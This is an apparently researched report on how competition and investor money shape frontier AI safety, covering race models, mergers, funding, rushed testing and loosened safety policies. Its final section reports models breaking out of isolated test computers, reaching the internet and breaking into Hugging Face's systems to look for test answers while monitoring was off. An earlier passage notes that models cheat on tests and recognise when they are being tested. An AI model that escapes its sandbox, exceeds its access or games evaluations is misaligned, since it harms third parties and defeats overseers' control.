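Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the AI race quantitatively in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI models to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe in the model is a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI.

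In Gan's model, developers use their computing power to serve customers, do safety research and make their AI systems more capable. Safety research always gets 5% of that power, and each developer chooses how much goes to capability research. A slower developer gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it is also exposed for longer to the dangers of the systems it already has. The results below use Gan's main assumptions.

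| Arrangement | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

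The common rule sets the same research share for every developer, at the level that maximizes their combined earnings. It nearly stops capability research at first, but the work eventually gets done because the supply of computing power doubles every six months.

#### Why each developer hurries

To explain the difference between 18 and 69 months, Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which is roughly the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, because the only cost of waiting is that profits come a month later. A racing developer requires

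*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The prize for commercial leadership is a share *π* of everything the developers stand to earn, and *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning that prize.

Each of the three developers bears only a third of the danger it creates, so the reduction has to be three times as large, or 0.75 points. This externality is why the formula has *Nr* instead of *r*. The rest of the formula comes from the contest, which adds 7.5 points when *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, for a total of about 8.3. A developer in a race therefore refuses many delays that would benefit all three.

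The contest appears to be the main cause of the danger, but its share depends on which of two causes Gan removes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from removing both. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The two causes reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize.

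More developers make both causes worse. Each developer bears a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals from which it could take the prize. But this result assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. Gan also considers the case where each new developer adds its own danger. Each developer may then slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises with every developer added, from one to five.

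#### How much depends on the inputs

Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until three racing developers would choose to spend 50% on research. So the model can't show that developers really race this hard, only how strong the contest would have to be if they did and what would follow from a common rule.

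The conclusions are weaker if the danger is lower. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, a gain of 21 points instead of 69. The contest then explains 44% of the gap on average, so the externality is the larger cause. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the chance should be higher for a race at full speed than in these general estimates. But below about 12%, the assumption of 50% research can't hold for a contest of any strength, because impatience and the externality alone push developers beyond it. The assumption also fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.

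Sixty-nine months is not the best length for society. The model's payoffs leave out what developers earn from customers during the period, and the common rule doesn't account for the public's gains from better AI or its losses in a catastrophe. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

#### Publication, restraint and audits

Gan finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer would also have to count all the danger its research added, because that research would advance all the others and raise the danger they share.

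Real publication would be slower and less complete than in the model. A developer that published after six months would keep a six-month lead and could withhold some research. Foreign rivals would also read the findings. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so it omits the harm that criminals could do with published methods.

Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If only one slows to the pace set by the rule, the others cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement under the rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow a firm that credibly commits to slowing down. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer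 would have without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

Audits don't remove the reason to hurry either. Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Each developer would gain as much from going faster as before, so it would still spend 50% of its computing power on research. Audits could still reduce risk by requiring more safety work. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the developers would respond by raising their research share to 75%, at the expense of customers. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

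### Competition among the businesses that buy AI

Competition may improve safety further down the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that might use it to run customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays the penalty. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra training that makes such errors rarer.

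The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others, and it doesn't care that their profits fall. By Tsoy's formulas, if five businesses sell products that are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), each gains almost four times as much from a cut in its own costs as the industry does, and the difference comes from its rivals' profits.

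The developer may invest too little in safety because its safety work benefits every agency, but it has to bargain with each one over the price and receives only part of that benefit. The agencies would be better off if they all paid it to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that result.

This is weaker support for competition than it first appears, because competition also reduces the agencies' profits. As more agencies enter the market, each has less reason to invest in safety, but the developer has more, because its investment benefits more customers. Total safety investment can therefore fall at first and rise later.

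Unlike the other models, Tsoy's paper covers frequent, limited errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. A business learns about these errors from its customers and bears at least some of the harm. It would learn about a loss of control too late, and most of the harm would fall on other people. The paper's main model also has only one developer, so it can't show what happens when several developers compete. An authority could welcome competition among businesses that use AI and still worry about a race among frontier developers without contradicting itself.

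### The dilemma for competition authorities

If fewer frontier developers meant less haste, a competition authority might have a reason to allow a merger it would normally block. In Gan's main case, going from three developers to two reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. But in Polborn's model the same merger would slightly increase the danger, and the authority has no data to determine which model is closer to the truth.

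The harm a merger does to customers is easier to predict. In the simplest textbook model, where identical firms choose how much to sell and production costs nothing, going from three firms to two raises the price by a third. Customers would also have fewer alternatives if the remaining developers neglected the everyday faults that Tsoy studies.

Concentration also gives the surviving companies more power. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe fierce competition among foundation model developers, but they expect economies of scale to push the market towards fewer companies, because a company with more customers can spread the high cost of training more widely. They warn that if AI becomes capable enough to transform the economy, a concentrated market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. A company with that much power would be harder to regulate,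 which also matters for safety.

A merger also doesn't require anyone to slow down. The combined company could spend its larger budget on speed, especially if it still had one strong rival or feared a foreign one. The authority would permanently give up some competition in return for caution it couldn't enforce, unless it attached conditions to the merger and had the expertise to check them.

Reducing the reward for arriving first may work better than reducing the number of developers. If a lead were half as decisive in Gan's model, three racing developers would spend 8% on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%, slightly lower than if one of the three were removed. Decisiveness matters even more in Polborn's example. With two developers, the risk falls from 42% to 7% when 10% stronger technology gives a developer odds of winning of 1.3 to 1 instead of 17 to 1.

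Competition authorities already know some ways to reduce first-mover advantages. They can make it easier for customers to switch, for example by requiring developers to let them take their stored data and instructions to another model. This would help a late developer win customers back, but it would also tend to lower prices, and Choi and colleagues found that price competition can make an ordinary race to the bottom more likely. They also doubt that policymakers have the tools to change first-mover advantages much, and consider direct regulation of risky releases justified where those tools fall short.

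Choi and colleagues recommend limiting how closely developers' technologies resemble one another, because similar technologies give rivals more reason to rush. An authority reviewing a merger could take this into account. Two proposed mergers might leave the same number of developers, but one might eliminate a company that copies the leader's methods, while the other eliminates the only company trying a different approach.

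## How does investors' money add to the pressure?

Real frontier developers answer to investors, unlike the firms in these models, which decide for themselves when to release. Investors pay for chips and data centres long before anyone knows what the finished AI systems will earn. Their money adds to the pressure mainly because developers commit to spending it years ahead and then need revenue on a schedule, whether or not the next model is ready.

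### Where the money comes from

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on data centres, equipment and other long-lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined forecasts for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. Some of that has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Even so, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five largest technology companies now spend more on AI than their operations bring in. They have to cover the difference with savings, new shares or debt.

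Venture capital, which is money for young private companies, has also moved towards AI. AI companies received 61% of the world total in 2025, according to the OECD. Crunchbase, which collects data on start-ups, put their share at about 80% in the first quarter of 2026, though one enormous deal by OpenAI accounts for much of the increase.

That deal brought OpenAI $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the reference site youraireference.pages.dev (2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. By November OpenAI had reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

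Anthropic then held an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The price of $83 per share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of Musk's AI company, raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Based on the share numbers Anthropic (2026) published, it received about $79.4 billion before fees, and existing shareholders received the rest. The shares opened 34% higher the next day, which briefly put Anthropic's value above $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

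In June, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, and in August its finance chief told staff to expect the listing in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

### Bills that come before the revenue

A developer has to order computing power years before it knows how many customers it will have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little and might not earn enough to pay if it ordered too much. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

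By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. About $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was conditional or came with a right to terminate, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). But Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, as Sean reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

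Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have made few commitments to Anthropic. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes the company's conclusion: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Releasing a new model is one way to do that, but releasing it before it is ready is risky because disappointed customers can easily leave.

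*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) finds that some of the companies that collect these payments also finance Anthropic as shareholders and lenders. In April 2026, for example, Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion, of which $20 billion depended on milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years (inter.capital). The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined Anthropic's May funding round, according to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

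A supplier can have good reasons to invest in a fast-growing customer, but part of its sales then depends on its own money, which makes outside demand look stronger than it is. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both the sales and the investment. Milestones could also put direct pressure on a developer, especially if they include sales targets that would be harder to reach if a model were late.

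### A year of Anthropic's bills

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Its revenue in the three months before that date was $16.956 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Four quarters at that level would bring in $67.8 billion, $2.9 billion less than the commitments due that year, and Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other expenses.

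Anthropic expects to grow, so the comparison depends on how fast it does. This table shows what its revenue would be over those 12 months at different constant growth rates.

| Growth per quarter | Revenue over 12 months | Commitments as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68 billion | 104% |
| 10% | $87 billion | 82% |
| 27% | $128 billion | 55% |
| 47% | $195 billion | 36% |

The last row continues the most recent rate of revenue growth, which was 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Zinner calculates that computing and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, and the 27% row shows about how fast Anthropic would have to grow every quarter to keep roughly that ratio. The comparison is imprecise because the commitments include some things other than computing and leave out any extra capacity that Anthropic buys along the way.

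If a delayed model held growth to 10% in the first quarter and growth then returned to 27%, revenue for the year would be about $17 billion lower, because each later quarter would start from a smaller base. No one knows how much growth a single model brings, and customers might make up the missed spending once it arrived. But a manager who believes that growth depends on new models would weigh a large loss of revenue against the benefits of another month of testing.

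Anthropic could pay these bills for a while even if sales disappointed. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. Together with the money from the listing, that would cover almost three years of payments at next year's level. But the bills keep rising. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so after the first 12 months the bills average about $117 billion a year, far more than it currently earns. According to AdValorem, higher computing costs have already turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

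OpenAI has depended more on outside money than Anthropic has. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), whereas Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A company that has to go back to investors for money every few months has more reason to worry about what they think of its latest model.

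### Releases as signals to investors

Investors can't inspect a developer's unreleased models, so they judge its prospects partly by what it launches. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model led investors to doubt that AI would need so many expensive chips. Investors also look at revenue, which partly reflects earlier releases. In the commentator Mowshowitz's judgement (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because users disliked its models while OpenAI's were impressive. This suggests that disappointing models hurt a developer, as late ones do.

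Investors also fear missing out. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November 2026, so those who waited for more evidence paid more. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports strong demand for the November shares and a final price above the range that Anthropic had proposed. When demand is this strong, an investor who asks for longer testing has little bargaining power, because somebody else will buy the shares without asking for it. On the other hand, a developer with so many buyers doesn't need to rush out a model to raise money.

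### How strong is the link to particular releases?

The clearest evidence of investor pressure concerns companies' general priorities. On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main measure would be "time-discounted revenue" instead of user numbers (Constantin, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, 2026). This measure gives revenue less weight the later it arrives. Brockman connected the change to the planned stock market listing and asked staff to consider revenue before starting a project. He also said that most projects should have a short horizon, such as six months (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI冲刺IPO*, 2026).

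OpenAI was under financial strain at the time. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). But Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that interfered with the company's mission (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). The memo set no release date, and it can't have prompted the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was already on sale.

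At a discount rate of 20% a year, delaying all of a product's revenue by two months reduces its present value by only about 3%. Delay costs far more when leads are short, because a late model then loses some sales for good. A revenue target therefore adds most to the pressure where competition is already close.

It is similarly unclear whether Anthropic timed a model launch to suit its listing. Claude Fable 5.2 was at the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking on 17 November, a day before Anthropic set its share price. Having a strong new model then was useful to the company, but frontier developers now release models so often that a launch near the listing was likely anyway. Proof would require evidence such as a message in which managers moved the launch to suit investors, or a funding contract that depended on the date.

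Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to publish for investors, comes closer to committing the company to speed. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails to use its AI to build better AI. This ties the business plan to rapid development, though the company could still test each finished model for as long as it liked before release.

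### What financial supervisors warn about

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased and that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. In December it cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of it financed from outside the companies, mostly through debt. The Bank worried that this debt would spread the damage from a fall in share prices to lenders, and that the growing financial links among AI companies, such as suppliers financing their own customers, would make the losses worse.

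The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was at first less worried about debt. In October 2025 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the boom to the dot-com bubble but thought a crash was less likely to endanger the financial system, because technology companies were paying for most of the investment with their own cash. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that even a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, could cut world economic growth by 0.4 percentage points.

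That same month, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, reported in *Financing the AI boom* that funding for AI was shifting from cash to debt. Private credit to AI-related companies, which comes from investment funds instead of banks, had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. Ehsan's finding that spending now exceeds operating cash suggests that the IMF's reassurance has become less convincing.

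The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, has concentrated instead on how banks use AI and how much they rely on a few suppliers, the main subjects of its October 2025 report on the technology. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, separately warned the G20 countries that asset prices in general could be out of line with an uncertain economic outlook.

These supervisors fear a financial crash and say little about unsafe models. But debt matters for release decisions because a lender expects payment on a fixed date, while a shareholder can wait. A crash could reduce the danger from a race by leaving developers less money to build stronger models. It could also increase the danger, because a developer close to running out of money might cut safety staff or sell a model it would otherwise have held back.

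### False claims about AI

Deceiving investors about AI is commonly called "AI washing". In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a company that sold voice ordering to drive-through restaurants and hadn't disclosed how often people had to step in.

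In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought a more serious case, accusing Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers abroad were doing it by hand. The FTC has acted against similar claims made to consumers, including DoNotPay's promise of a "robot lawyer".

These cases discourage companies from satisfying impatient investors by pretending to have a working product. They don't apply to a developer that truthfully sells a powerful but poorly tested model. Securities law could matter more for frontier developers as they list their shares, because a listed company that misleads investors about its safety tests can face legal action from both the SEC and its own shareholders. Securities lawyers would then also have to consider changes to a published safety framework.

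### When investors favour caution

Investors lose money when a product fails badly enough, so they can also push a company to wait. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day in February 2023 after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope. Google still opened Bard to the public the following month. The drop probably reflected investors' fear that Google was behind Microsoft as well as their concern about the mistake, so it gave Google reason both to be more careful and to hurry.

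Investors don't always reward spending on AI. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in value after its October 2026 results, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), as growth in advertising slowed while the company kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion. Such reactions may restrain the next round of building, but they also increase the need to earn money quickly from data centres that companies have already paid for.

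Disclosure rules require a company to write down what could go wrong. Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that Anthropic devoted 69,800 words of its prospectus to risks, against 15,600 in Meta's. Those risks include the possibility that AI could endanger humanity. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about harm to the public. It focuses on investors because securities law protects people who buy shares, and a thorough warning also makes it harder for them to sue later. Disclosure therefore helps the public mainly when investors respond by asking for safer products.

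Insurance could do more, because an insurer can charge a careless company higher premiums or refuse to cover it. Insurance works best for frequent, limited accidents that insurers can price. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Neither insurers nor shareholders would therefore bear more than a small part of the loss from the worst outcomes.

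Abundant money can also pay for safety researchers and computing power for tests, and it can let a company take more time. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms. Anthropic's cash reserves would let it survive a delay that might bankrupt a smaller company. Whether it would choose to wait depends partly on who controls it. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' interests against responsible AI development (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), and Mowshowitz expects a special class of shares to keep its founders largely in charge. New shareholders therefore couldn't simply vote for faster releases. They could still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and lower the value of its employees' shares.

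### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the company's platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

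Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. The best-known began in October 2024, when the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued over his suicide. A federal judge let most of that case go ahead in May 2025. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with several families. The lawsuits probably cost Character.AI money in legal bills and settlements, as well as revenue from the young users it gave up.

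The lawsuits are unlikely to fully explain Character.AI's troubles. In August 2024, before the Florida lawsuit, Google hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence to its technology. Character.AI lost the people who had built its models and stopped trying to build the most advanced ones itself. It also had to compete for users with ChatGPT and other general chatbots that could play the same roles. Google was a defendant in several of the same lawsuits and survived them, and Character.AI might have too if its business had been stronger.

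Many of Character.AI's early investors also sold their stakes at a profit in the 2024 deal. They had financed the product during its fastest growth, and most of the legal costs came after they sold. If investors expect to sell before anyone sues over harm, the threat of a lawsuit gives them little reason to ask the company to delay a release.

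## Has competition weakened safety work in practice?

Anthropic has said that competition was one reason it weakened its safety promises. It is harder to establish whether competition has also made developers' actual safety work worse. People close to OpenAI have described rushed tests and blamed the wish to keep up with rivals, but testing has also suffered because models have become harder to test and people have made ordinary mistakes.

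### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had up to six months. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless" and that some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

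The newspaper's sources attributed the shorter tests to OpenAI's desire to release models faster and keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Such a direct link between shorter tests and competition is rare, but the sources were anonymous and may not have known how executives chose the dates. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, supported part of the account when OpenAI released o3 that month, writing that it had tested the model in a relatively short time.

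OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tests and checking versions of a model close to the final one. A few days later, it explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs tests it can repeat quickly. Experts still run slower examinations to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

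This explanation is plausible, because the number of days is a poor measure of effort. Ten testers working for 26 weeks put in as many hours as 260 testers working for one week, and a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But some steps have to happen in order: a tester finds a fault, an engineer fixes it, and the tester checks the repair.

Some dangers also take a long time to notice. Testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work, according to a source quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. An automated test would have found them sooner only if somebody had thought to look for them. Automation is also linked to competition, since OpenAI needs faster tests partly because it releases models more often.

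OpenAI seems to have planned the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe. Windows Central reports that the company sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests, and a source said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners. It presented GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference, perhaps to upstage a rival. But companies without close rivals also set launch dates in advance, so the date isn't proof that competition caused the rush.

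### Models released before their safety reports

Developers usually publish a report, often called a system card or model card, on how they tested a new model and what they found. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

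A missing report doesn't prove that the developer skipped the tests. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and had not yet published the model card because the release was experimental. But when a report is late, people are using the model before outsiders can check the tests. Competition might explain why these companies didn't wait to publish the reports before releasing their models, but none of them gave it as a reason, and writing up the results may have been a low priority.

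The day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release, as it had for its research tool, deep research. But it had published the deep research system card about three weeks after launching the tool. A company in a hurry could delay or skip a report without breaking such a promise, because it decides which models count as frontier models and how soon a report has to follow.

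Some safety reports have since become much longer. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report, and it has promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. This is evidence against a general decline in safety work, but a report's length shows how much a company disclosed, not how well it tested its models. A model with more abilities needs a longer report even if testers spend less time on each ability.

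### Outside testers who can't keep up

More outside evaluation could make up for shorter tests inside a company, but outside testers also complain of too little time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some say they get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share a single connection with other testers and reach its usage limit before they can finish a thorough evaluation.

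Competition is only part of the explanation. Tests have become more expensive because harder tasks use more computing power. One firm wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. Chris Canal, its chief executive, said that information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the firm would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Models also cheat more on tests and increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A developer with no rivals would still face these problems, although it could give testers more time to deal with them.

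Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks testers face the short deadlines and limited access because they depend on the companies. Developers give them access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." A tester who complains publicly about a deadline risks losing access to the next model. The number of outside evaluations can therefore rise while each one becomes less thorough or less independent.

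Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable model could already cause harm at that stage. A developer would find it harder to cut those tests short to meet a launch date, but it would have to give outsiders access to its most secret work.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, concluded that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

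If several developers adopted such a clause, one careless release could give all of them a reason to loosen their safeguards. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once a dangerous system is on the market, a developer can argue that a second one adds little to the danger, even if both are very dangerous. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expects to take rivals' behaviour into account, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened any safeguard in response to that behaviour.

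Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause if it couldn't put required safeguards in place in time. The policy, first published in September 2023, set capability thresholds and required stricter safeguards for models that passed them. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. But more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

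#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

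Anthropic had also hoped that passing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Without government help, Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

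Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the new policy that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

#### How critics read the change

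Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*) that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking example because it had talked so much about safety. He also blames the companies for the race, arguing that if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, their rivals would have had to follow the same rules.

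Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic. They point out that the promise to pause was never unconditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second broadened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also agree with Anthropic that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards.

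They still worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic's new reports and safety goals only partly make up for this, because the company sets the goals and largely judges its own progress.

Anthropic's is the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself gives competition as a reason. But a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for a choice that saves it money, and some of Anthropic's other reasons, such as inconclusive tests, would apply even if it had no rivals.

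The immediate effect on safety work was small because Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, but the effect on future work could be larger. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has a much higher threshold for automated research and no longer commits Anthropic to making that case.

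Competition has sometimes strengthened safety policies too. Within months of Anthropic publishing the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies try to match their rivals' safeguards. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. The cost condition limits the promise, because a company under competitive pressure is most likely to cut expensive safeguards.

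### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models escaped from their isolated computers, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach of Hugging Face's systems to the models' training, gaps in monitoring and slow escalation, but doesn't mention pressure to release. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand how serious this was, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests. Its monitoring software wasn't running on those tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system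 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

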